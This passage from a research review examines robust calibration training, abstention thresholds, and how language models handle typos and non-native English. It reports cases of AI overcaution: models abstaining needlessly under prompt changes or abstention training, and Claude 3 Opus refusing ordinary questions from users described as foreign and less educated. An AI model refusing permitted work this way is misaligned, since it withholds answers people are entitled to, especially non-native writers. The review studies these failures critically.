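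Robust training can also reduce the abstention that noise makes necessary. Brom's noise training raised Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands from 93.0% to 94.6%. This cut the shortfall from a 95% target from 2 points to 0.4, so the system would need to withhold only a fifth as many answers if confidence ranked the errors as well as before. Depending on how common noise is, this could outweigh some needless abstention on clean text.

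### The price of restoring a guarantee

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a repair can reduce coverage. It tested 25 models that, like Laya and Jev, return a probability for each option, using matching questions in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

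For each model, Du and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English, where coverage averaged 85%. The same threshold gave 92.6% accuracy in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, where coverage was already down to 80%. Restoring 95% accuracy with a separate threshold for each language reduced coverage to 73% overall and 60% in Tamil.

These averages imply that, with the English threshold, the models answered about 80 of every 100 Tamil questions and got 8 wrong. With the stricter threshold, they answered 60 and got 3 wrong. The 20 extra abstentions removed about 5 errors and 15 right answers. If confidence had ranked the answers perfectly, 4 or 5 extra abstentions would have been enough, so most of the lost coverage was due to imperfect ranking. Ranking was also worse in Tamil than in English, with an AUROC of 85.3% compared with 89.5%.

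The study did not test robust calibration training, and a change of language affects a text differently from a few typos, so the figures can't predict the training's effect on noisy English. But noise creates the same difficulty if accuracy falls faster than confidence and the ranking gets worse. Noise may be harder to handle, because a system can easily detect Tamil and apply a separate threshold, but it can't do the same for perturbations it fails to detect. With a single threshold strict enough for such inputs, the system would also withhold right answers on clean ones.

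Setting the new thresholds also requires labelled data for each kind of text. With 50 labelled questions per language, the new thresholds gave 93.7% accuracy on other questions, still below the target. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with 200 labelled questions per language and 94.9% with 500.

### Abstention in words

A model can also abstain by writing "I don't know" or choosing an equivalent option. Changing a confidence threshold does not recover an answer in these cases, because the output does not contain one.

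Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) show in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* how easily a prompt can trigger such abstention. They gave three commercial models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The loss ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on one dataset to 38.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano on another. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

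The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation". When they replaced the word "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Small versions of Google's Gemma 4 abstained more after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This difference mostly disappeared in the larger versions.

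It is less clear how much of the abstention was needless. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so this result is consistent with the models solving about a third of the questions and guessing the rest. A separate program found the correct conclusion in the models' reasoning in 40.6% of these cases. By either measure, the models had effectively found the answer in a large minority of the abstentions, but not in most.

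The abstentions were also selective. The averages imply that the models were right on about 91% of the questions they still answered, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. A system that needs 95% accuracy can reasonably decline questions it has a 66% chance of getting right. However, "Unknown" can also be an answer to these logic problems, meaning that the premises don't settle the conclusion. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Some of the apparent abstentions may therefore be ordinary reasoning errors.

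### Over-abstention after training

Some training methods reward a model for declining. TruthRL, one of three such methods tested by Zhang and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining. A model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-1$ if it answers, so it should abstain when

$$p<\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Setting the reward $r$ to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 should in theory make the model decline when its confidence is below 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. But in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than 5 points between the three settings. In a separate test with one model, coverage fell abruptly when $r$ was raised from −1 to −0.9, even though the best policy at −0.9 is to decline only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Further increases had little consistent effect. If such a model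 abstains too often, retraining it with a different reward may therefore not fix the problem.

With $r=0$, about 84% of the questions TruthRL's models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. By that standard, the other 16% or so were needless abstentions, though the true share may be higher because the training also made the models better at answering. A threshold on the original models' confidence did equally well at the same coverage if it used a strong measure of confidence, based on how closely several sampled answers agreed in meaning. Training the models to abstain therefore did not clearly improve the choice of which questions to decline, and it removed the option of choosing a new threshold.

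Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found much more severe over-abstention. They tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, with access to passages from a wiki. Two of the models had been through Trust-Align, which trains a model to refuse if the documents it receives don't support an answer:

| Trust-Align model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
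|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 43.6% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

Accuracy here covers all the answerable questions and counts an abstention as wrong, so the trained models were right on about 52% and 57% of the questions they attempted. That is hardly better than their accuracy on all the questions before training, so declining more than half of them reduced coverage but did little to avoid errors. Missing evidence can't explain much of the abstention, because the search found the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

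The order of training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models gave substantially fewer correct answers when they learned to refuse harmful requests first and questions beyond their knowledge second. The opposite order preserved their performance and still taught both kinds of refusal.

Abstention training doesn't have to make a model less useful. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning increased abstention on unanswerable questions while accuracy on answerable ones also rose. But *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models worse at declining questions they should not answer. Whether a model abstains too much or too little therefore depends on what the training rewards and which examples it includes.

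None of these methods trained models to stay calibrated on perturbed text, but they suggest a risk for any robust calibration training that teaches a model to express doubt in words. If the training examples mostly pair misspelt questions with expressions of doubt, the model may learn to decline questions because they are misspelt, which would particularly affect non-native writers.

A test for needless abstention needs both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, so that acting is right in one version and wrong in the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. The best of 17 models succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. A similar test for robust calibration training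 could present each question in a clean version, a misspelt version with the same answer, and a version without the information needed to answer it. Extra refusals on the misspelt version would count as needless only if the model got the question right when made to answer.

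## What happens with text from non-native writers

Non-native speakers of English outnumber native speakers, so their errors and unusual phrasing probably make up much of the benign noise in the English text that language models receive. Whether robust calibration training helps or harms these writers depends partly on how closely the training noise resembles their English.

### How learner English differs from training noise

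Misspellings are a small part of what learners get wrong. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, report how corrections are distributed in three collections of learner writing:

| Kind of error | FCE | NUCLE | W&I+LOCNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and other determiners | 10.9% | 16.0% | 11.3% |
| Prepositions | 11.2% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
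| Verb tense, form and agreement | 11.3% | 14.0% | 11.9% |
| Spelling | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Everything else, such as punctuation, word choice and word order | 57.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |

The noise in Brom's voice-command experiment included spelling and punctuation errors but almost no errors in grammar or word choice. Alajrami and colleagues also removed function words such as "the", which is closer to the errors learners make. But only 43% of learners' determiner errors are omissions. In 37% they add a determiner that doesn't belong, and in the rest they choose the wrong one. Of their preposition errors, 65% are a wrong choice of preposition.

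Typos usually involve a neighbouring key or a dropped letter, more or less at random, while a beginner may misspell English words by following the sound rules of another language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) used a language model to imitate such errors, and the model produced "Translejt de following lajn" for a Polish writer. These misspellings are systematic, so a model could learn to read them, but training on random typos would give it little practice.

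The kind of error also affects accuracy. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested five open models on deciding whom a pronoun referred to, inserting one kind of error at a time into the sentences. With errors in about 30% of the words, wrong prepositions lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, verb errors by 6, misspellings by 5 and determiner errors by 3. A wrong preposition can obscure how the parts of a sentence relate, even when every word is spelled correctly.

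Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of words. When Marcuzzi and colleagues mixed the four kinds of error, accuracy on the broad MMLU exam fell by only 0.1 to 1.2 points at a 10% error rate and by 1.2 to 2.5 points at 20%.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found much larger losses on the same exam. They used software to rewrite the questions as beginners in English with eight different first languages might write them, and separately added typos. GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the originals and 80.8% with the heaviest typos, but only 68.8% to 73.7% on the rewritten questions. With both changes, it averaged 66.0%. The combined loss is close to the sum of the separate losses, so training that removed all the harm from typos would still leave a loss of about 15 points from the wording.

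The difference between the two studies probably comes from the rewriting. Liu, Yang and colleagues chose the beginner level to make the effect as large as possible, but a beginner's vocabulary doesn't include many of the technical terms in exam questions. Some rewritten questions may therefore lack information needed to answer them. Lower accuracy on those questions wouldn't be a failure of robustness, and the model should be less confident when answering them.

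On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, typos did more harm than non-native wording. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 52.9% with the heaviest typos and to 64.3% with non-native wording. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 19.2 points to typos and only 0.6 to non-native wording. A model's performance on typos is a poor guide to its performance on learner English, so a study that trains and tests only on typos can't establish what the training does for non-native writers.

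### Lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate the aspects of fluency that affect a model's answers. They took requests that real users had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of skill. For each translation, they set a target level from 1 to 4 on five dimensions from a rubric for second-language essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). This produced 190,911 prompt variants. Thirty-four open models answered the same sample of 5,000 variants, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

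A one-point gain in any of the four dimensions went with a better answer, with the smallest effect being 0.04 points and the largest 0.14. One-point gains in all four therefore add up to between 0.26 and 0.46 points, more than the roughly 0.21 points gained with a model ten times larger.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that the gap comes less from surface mistakes than from vocabulary and the way a request is developed. Their results only partly support this. Mechanics and content had the two largest effects on answer quality, while vocabulary and grammar had smaller ones. They left organisation out of this analysis because its scores overlapped too much with the others. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings on three models, organisation had almost no effect, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. Better grammar seems unlikely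 to make answers worse, so this analysis may not have separated the dimensions cleanly.

The effect of mechanics is encouraging for noise training, which usually covers spelling and punctuation. The effect of content is harder to interpret, because a prompt at the lowest content level is meant to be vague or incomplete, and the grader judged each answer against a full translation of the original request. Some of the lower grades may reflect details that the answering model never received. This problem seems to have been limited, since people who compared 100 translations with the originals rated how well they preserved meaning at 4.13 out of 5, and prompts with lower content targets were rated no worse.

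All the variants were machine-generated from Chinese requests, so they may miss errors typical of people with other first languages, and perhaps some typical of Chinese speakers too. The grading model's scores correlated only 0.55 with human graders' scores. The study didn't measure confidence, and calibration would be hard to define for most of these tasks, because an email or a story is not simply right or wrong.

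Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 real people. On tasks with an objectively right answer, accuracy for native and non-native writers differed by at most about 1 percentage point for each of five models. GPT-4o, for example, answered 94% of native writers' prompts correctly and 93% of non-native writers'. Most participants rated their English at the two highest levels of the European scale, so these results provide little evidence about beginners.

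On one task, GPT-4o was instead more accurate on the non-native text. Participants wrote food reviews to match a given rating, and GPT-4o recovered the rating from 84% of the non-native reviews but only 77% of the native ones. Its errors on the native reviews often came from reading them as more positive than the writer intended. Each participant wrote new text, so the two groups' prompts differed in content and tone as well as correctness. A model's accuracy can therefore differ between groups even if grammatical errors don't affect it.

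### Refusals triggered by a description of the user

In another experiment, Reusens and colleagues told the model whether the writer was a native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on non-native writers' prompts fell from 87% to 63%. It also fell to 63% on native writers' prompts that were wrongly labeled as non-native, so the label must have caused the drop. The model had started to answer some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

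The best-known evidence of extra refusals for non-native users also involves a description of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The questions themselves stayed the same. They recorded how often three models picked none of the options:

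| | No biography | US, less educated | Foreign, highly educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% |

Only Claude 3 Opus refused more often, and only when the user was both foreign and poorly educated. Many of these refusals were needless, because the model answered the same questions correctly when the prompt included no user biography. In one case it declined because the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in his small village. It also refused to tell some users when ovulation occurs.

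Some of the biographies were written in imitation broken English. In one, a Russian villager says, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of a user's stated background from the effect of unusual wording. But the stated background was probably the main trigger, because the refusals often mentioned the user's life or schooling, and an astrophysicist's biography was written in similar English, yet the refusal rate for that group was almost normal. Nothing in the study connects the refusals to robust calibration training.

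These three models date from 2023 and 2024. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a related experiment on newer models that separates identity from wording more cleanly. Haq and Saldías gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user stated a race or nationality in standard English, while in others the request was in African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), with no stated identity.

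Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, while the dialect requests lowered it to nearly zero. So the dialect did not make these two models more cautious, and Haq and Saldías worry instead that dialect speakers receive less filtered answers. However, the dialect requests, unlike the plain request, also said that the user needed help, which may account for some of the difference. Dialects also have their own grammatical rules, so the result may not apply to learners' errors.

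Refusals were also rare when *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06% and Gemini-3-Flash none. The questions were in other languages rather than non-native English, but the results suggest that current models seldom refuse a text just because it isn't in standard English. If robust calibration training made such refusals common, the increase would be easy to see.

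### Harmless variation or a warning sign

Robust calibration training could teach a model that unusual English doesn't change the right answer, so that it answers with nearly the same confidence as it does for standard English. This can happen if the altered examples keep their right answers and the model learns to get them right. If it keeps getting them wrong, or if training pairs them with expressions of doubt, it can instead learn to treat unusual English as a sign that its answer is probably wrong.

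The second lesson can be correct for the training noise and still wrong for learners. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on clean text, 65% on heavily misspelt training text and 85% on learner text. If it detects unusual English but can't distinguish learner text from the training noise, it will report 65% confidence on both. That is calibrated for the noise but 20 points too low for learner text, and a system that requires 80% confidence to answer would decline every question from a non-native writer. As shown earlier, a model that can detect noise need not be underconfident on clean text, but in this example it is underconfident on learner text instead.

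If the training noise is milder, with accuracy on it at 89%, the model will be 4 points overconfident on learner text rather than underconfident. If it has trained only on typos, it may not recognise a correctly spelt sentence with a wrong preposition as unusual. It would then report the 90% confidence that suits clean text, which is 5 points too high for learner text.

The closest test of both possibilities predates today's large language models. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) changed nouns, verbs and adjectives to the forms that lowered a model's performance most. For example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The models had to find the answer to each question in a passage. Some had trained only on answerable questions, and others also on unanswerable ones, for which the right response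 was "no answer".

Training models to respond "no answer" made them more sensitive to changes in word forms. When Tan and colleagues changed word forms at random, BERT lost 2.2 points on answerable questions if it had trained only on such questions, and 7.1 points if it had also trained on unanswerable ones. Under the worst-case changes, it lost 10.4 and 23.7 points, respectively. The models tended to respond "no answer" to the altered questions, though their training had never paired bad grammar with that response. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may be more sensitive because allowing for "no answer" narrows the range of wordings they accept for each real answer.

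They then trained SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, on the original examples plus four altered copies of each, with the right answers unchanged. They chose the altered forms at random but favoured those that had fooled the model most often. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The last column comes from a new attack on each version of the model:

| SpanBERT | All questions, clean | Answerable questions, clean | Answerable questions, attacked |
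|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 87.71 | 88.52 | 69.47 |
| After one pass | 86.00 | 86.80 | 82.76 |
| After four passes | 87.08 | 86.15 | 82.92 |

The score on attacked questions rose by more than 13 points, so most of the needless "no answer" responses must have disappeared. This supports the view that training can teach a model to treat unusual word forms as harmless.

The table shows a small drop in clean performance, though Tan and colleagues describe it as preserved. After four passes, the score had fallen by 0.6 points on all questions and by 2.4 on the answerable ones. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so the score on those must have risen by about 1 point. The model had apparently become somewhat more likely to say "no answer" to clean questions, which would explain both changes. The clean drop was larger for a translation model, whose BLEU score, which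 measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8 after one pass and was 40.6 after four. Neither model was compared with one given the same amount of extra training on clean text, so longer training may explain some of these losses.

The altered sentences also only partly resembled learner English. Native speakers from the US thought that about three quarters of a sample of the questions could have come from a second-language speaker or a beginner, and that 14% could not have come from a person at all. The training favoured forms that confuse the model over forms that learners use.

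Marcuzzi and colleagues came closer to real errors and used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned two copies on about 9,000 examples from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, with the same answers and the same order of examples. One copy saw clean questions, and the other saw questions with determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors in the proportions that learners make them:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean questions | Questions with 30% errors |
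|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuned on clean questions | 62.6% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuned on questions with errors | 63.8% | 59.0% |

Training on learner errors did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean questions, and it recovered about half of the accuracy lost to errors. On MMLU, it also left clean accuracy unchanged but did not make the model more robust. The model had learned to handle errors in one kind of question, but not to read learner English in general.

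This experiment doesn't show how the model's confidence changed. The training answers were the model's own correct answers to the clean versions of the questions. Every question with errors was therefore paired with a correct, fluent answer, even when an error made the question's meaning unclear. This seems more likely to make a model overconfident on learner text than too cautious.

The errors can also push a model towards particular wrong answers. The mixed errors lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on sentences that contradicted a gender stereotype, and by 4.8 points on sentences that agreed with one. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the models fell back on the stereotype once the grammar became hard to follow. A model that relies on a stereotype instead of the grammar may be just as confident as before.

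One calibration result does come from non-standard English. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, the commercial model from Brom's experiments, which its maker says it trained for calibrated decisions. When the task was to identify features of Indian English, Jev's ECE was 6.3%, the lowest of 22 models and less than half its median of 15.7% on similar tasks. Unusual English therefore doesn't always harm calibration, though in this task the unusual forms were the evidence rather than an obstacle. The maker has not published its training method, so outsiders can't tell whether it included perturbed text.

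### The comparison that would decide

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that treats unusual English as harmless from one that treats it as a warning sign. The following figures are invented:

| Training | Native version: accuracy / confidence | Non-native version: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 85% / 88% | 80% / 87% |
| Robust, unusual English treated as harmless | 85% / 86% | 83% / 85% |
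| Robust, unusual English treated as a warning sign | 85% / 86% | 83% / 72% |

Both robust models gain 3 points of accuracy on text from non-native writers, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. But the second is 11 points underconfident on that text, so an 80% confidence threshold would probably withhold many of its correct answers.

To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to test two copies of a model, differing only in whether their training text was perturbed, on native and non-native versions of the same questions. They would record accuracy, mean confidence and needless abstentions in each case. The prompts should not mention the writer's background, since the experiments with labels and biographies show that mentioning it can by itself change a model's behaviour.

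The non-native versions should come from people at several levels of English, who could each put the same question in their own words. An editor could then correct each text in stages, starting with spelling and punctuation, then grammar, then word choice, and finally the order of ideas. Testing the model after each stage would show which errors affect its confidence. It would also be worth training one model on typos and another on real learner errors, because a model that has seen only typos may respond to a misspelt word but not to a misleading preposition.

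Someone who doesn't know the intended answers should also check whether each question still has the same answer in its non-native version. If the wording has made a question ambiguous, the model should be less confident, and counting that drop against the training would reward models that guess. Evaluators should score these questions separately, because the most useful response may be to ask the writer what they meant.

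## Whether larger models and more pretraining shrink the cost

Much of the evidence on lost clean accuracy comes from models far smaller than those now in wide use. Larger models might be less sensitive to noise before robust training, which would leave it less to correct. They might also lose less clean accuracy for the same gain in robustness. Pretraining, in turn, might supply data that robust training would otherwise lack. These are separate claims, though people often conflate them. For example, a model that copes well with typos could still lose a lot of clean accuracy when trained against stronger perturbations.

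### Sensitivity before any robust training

The clearest size comparison under typos comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, which tests models that return a probability for each option. All of them start from the same family of base models, Qwen3.5. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the typos affected 20% of the content words (not 20% of the characters):

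| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Answers changed by typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 86.3% | 17% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 93.3% | 8.3% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 88.3% | 8.3% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 93.7% | 5.0% |

The two Tev1 models are the fairest comparison because they come from the same developer, and the larger one changed half as many answers. The pattern is less clear above 4 billion parameters. One of the 9-billion models changed its answers at least as often as the 4-billion one, and the paper gives no figure for the 27-billion model it also tested. It also doesn't state how many items were used to calculate these rates. If the rates for the larger models are based on 300 sentence pairs, the difference between 8.3% and 5.0% is 10 answers, which could be due to chance.

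Lower sensitivity should also mean less underconfidence on clean text. As explained earlier, a model that trains on equal parts clean and noisy text, and can't tell them apart, becomes underconfident on clean text by half the difference in accuracy. Typos lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 10 points, which would make it 5 points underconfident if training changed only its confidence. For the larger models, the paper reports only the share of answers that changed, which is the most their accuracy could have fallen. Their underconfidence would be at most about 4 points, and at most 2.5 for Nimble-9B.

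The task matters at least as much as model size. The same typos changed 3% of the smallest model's answers when it sorted fictional emergency patients by urgency, and 27% on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Large models are also sensitive when the task is hard enough. Heavy typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points on following precise instructions. In the fluency study by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, a one-point gain in every dimension of fluency improved answers more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

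Size protects much less reliably against worst-case perturbations. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families to classify texts, then attacked them by appending ten tokens chosen to cause a wrong answer. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) but less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

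Model size also has no clear effect on resistance to attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) used two such attacks, TextFooler and A2T, on models trained to recognise biased or hateful text. On average, the attacks overturned 46.5% of the correct answers from the base version of BERT and 49.2% from the large version, which has three times as many parameters. For RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, the figures were 41.5% for the base version and 40.6% for the large one.

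### Clean accuracy after robust training

Whether a larger model loses less clean accuracy should depend on the cause of the loss. If the cause is underfitting, a larger model should help because it can fit more versions of each example. If the cause is wrong labels, a larger model can't correct them and may even memorise them more thoroughly. If the cause is fragile cues, a larger model would help only if it found stronger cues that perturbations leave intact, because the bound on clean and robust accuracy holds for classifiers of any size.

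Howe and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. They trained Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion, to resist their own attack. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts. Of these, 800 were clean in the first round and 200 from the fourth round onwards. On several tasks the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

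Larger models reached the same level of robustness in fewer rounds, but needed more computation overall. The computation per round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a round for the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much as one for the smallest, and needing fewer rounds did not make up for this. Where larger models started out more robust, they kept their lead but did not widen it.

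Howe and colleagues tracked clean accuracy during training, and it usually stayed the same or rose in both small and large models. There was therefore no visible loss that larger models could have reduced by needing fewer rounds of training. They could have missed a small loss, because they measured clean accuracy on 500 texts per task and present it only as curves. They also compare each model with itself before robust training, when it had had less training overall. The study of code models showed that such a comparison can hide a loss.

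The kind of attack probably matters more than model size or pretraining. Appended tokens leave the original text unchanged, so a model can become robust by learning to ignore odd material at the end, without giving up any cues in the original text. Results with the tokens in other positions fit this explanation. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Typos and changed words alter the text the model relies on, so training against them could still reduce clean accuracy, even though this training did not.

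Training with random tokens at the end of the text takes little compute, but it did little to make the larger models robust to worst-case perturbations. The smallest models became somewhat harder to attack, and the success rate of the worst-case attack fell from above 95% to below 75%. A developer who trains a large model on random noise because worst-case training hurts performance on clean text should therefore not expect much protection against a deliberate attacker.

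Turbal and colleagues compare clean accuracy at two sizes more directly. They trained each model with and without altered examples, which made up 10% of the training data in the first case. The figures below are averages over three datasets:

| Model | TextFooler: clean accuracy without / with altered examples | A2T: clean accuracy without / with altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 73.1% / 71.5% | 72.8% / 71.3% |
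| BERT large | 73.8% / 73.5% | 72.6% / 70.5% |
| RoBERTa base | 74.8% / 74.4% | 73.7% / 71.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 76.5% / 75.8% | 76.7% / 74.6% |

The larger model lost less clean accuracy than the smaller one only for BERT trained on TextFooler examples, where the loss was 0.3 points instead of 1.6. In the other three comparisons, the larger model lost slightly more. Training on TextFooler examples raised average accuracy under that attack by about 2 points for BERT base and about 6 for the other three models. Training on A2T examples lowered accuracy under attack by 1 to 2 points in all four models, so they lost accuracy on both clean and attacked text.

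Even the favourable BERT result is doubtful. With TextFooler examples in training, the large version's accuracy is exactly 2.05 points above the base version's on each of the three datasets, and without them it is exactly 0.75 points above on each. The two versions' A2T results also differ by a constant. Separately measured accuracies would almost never differ so uniformly, so the figures need checking before anyone draws a conclusion from them. The RoBERTa results don't have this pattern, and they provide no evidence that size reduces the loss.

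Training with random noise may barely hurt performance on clean text, which would leave little harm for a larger model to reduce. Brom's 322-million-parameter model lost no measurable clean accuracy, and neither did the 8-billion-parameter Llama model of Alajrami and colleagues. The claim that larger models lose less on clean text matters most for worst-case training, but the evidence from language models doesn't support it there so far.

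### What pretraining can supply

Part of the clean loss in image models comes from a shortage of data, as the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues with extra images showed. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested whether data from a different task can help. They first trained a network on worst-case perturbations of shrunken ImageNet photographs, then gave it a short period of worst-case training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100:

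| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / attacked | CIFAR-100: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% / 0.0% | 81.0% / 0.0% |
| Worst-case | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| Worst-case, after worst-case pretraining | 87.1% / 57.4% | 59.2% / 33.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while the loss of clean accuracy stayed at about 9 and 22 points. In one sense, this improved the tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy. A developer could perhaps exchange some of the added robustness for clean accuracy by training on smaller perturbations, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not try this.

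The gain hardly depended on having seen similar images. In a check with smaller networks, removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by only about 1 point. The kind of pretraining did matter, since pretraining on unaltered images, or on images altered to produce one particular wrong answer, gave no substantial robustness. This weakens the analogy with language models, because their ordinary pretraining includes no search for worst-case perturbations. It does include a lot of text with natural typos and unusual phrasing, so it may work more like training on random noise.

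Ordinary training on more text can make a language model easier to attack. Turbal and colleagues trained some models on 12,000 examples of a related task before training them on 600 examples of the target task. Compared with training on the 600 alone, this raised the average attack success rate from 46.5% to 53.0% for BERT base and from 41.5% to 49.0% for RoBERTa base. The increases were smaller for the large versions, at about 2 and 4 points. The extra training was fine-tuning, not pretraining, but the result shows that adding data does not replace training on the right perturbations. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT before this step suggests that broader pretraining can help, though the two models differ in other ways.

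Howe and colleagues found that model size made less difference to robustness in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and they suspect that Qwen2.5's much larger pretraining dataset is one reason. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and they estimate that Qwen2.5 was trained on at least 10 trillion. But the Qwen2.5 models also cover a narrower range of sizes, which would make any size effect look smaller.

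There is also a theoretical reason why more data might not help. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, analyse a simple classifier whose clean performance can get worse as the training set grows. In the simplest case, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and one feature $x$, which equals $\mu y$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight $w$ between $-W$ and $W$. An attacker can shift the feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Training on the worst shifts then chooses the weight that maximises

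$$w\,\bar u-\varepsilon\,|w|, \qquad \bar u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i .$$

Here $\bar u$ is the strength of the feature as estimated from $n$ examples. If the estimate is above $\varepsilon$, the classifier gives the feature full weight $W$. If it lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the best weight is zero, because the attacker could do more harm through the feature than the feature does good. Clean performance under the linear loss that Min and colleagues use is proportional to the average weight, which for $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$ works out as follows:

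| Training examples | Average weight, weak attacker ($\varepsilon=0.5$) | Average weight, strong attacker ($\varepsilon=1.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% of $W$ | 41% of $W$ |
| 16 | 84% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 16% |
| 400 | 100% | 2% |

With a weak attacker, more data improves clean performance because the classifier more reliably learns to use the feature. With a strong attacker, the classifier uses the feature only when a small sample happens to exaggerate its strength. More data corrects this error, and the classifier loses the clean performance it gained from the feature. This may explain what Tsipras and colleagues saw on handwritten digits.

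The theorem also describes a middle range, with $\varepsilon$ slightly below $\mu$, where more data first helps, then hurts, then helps again. The training rule above does not produce this pattern, because whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, a larger sample makes the estimate more likely to exceed $\varepsilon$, so clean performance only improves. The contrast between weak and strong attackers holds without the middle range, and Min and colleagues also find the contrast in a second model with right-or-wrong scoring.

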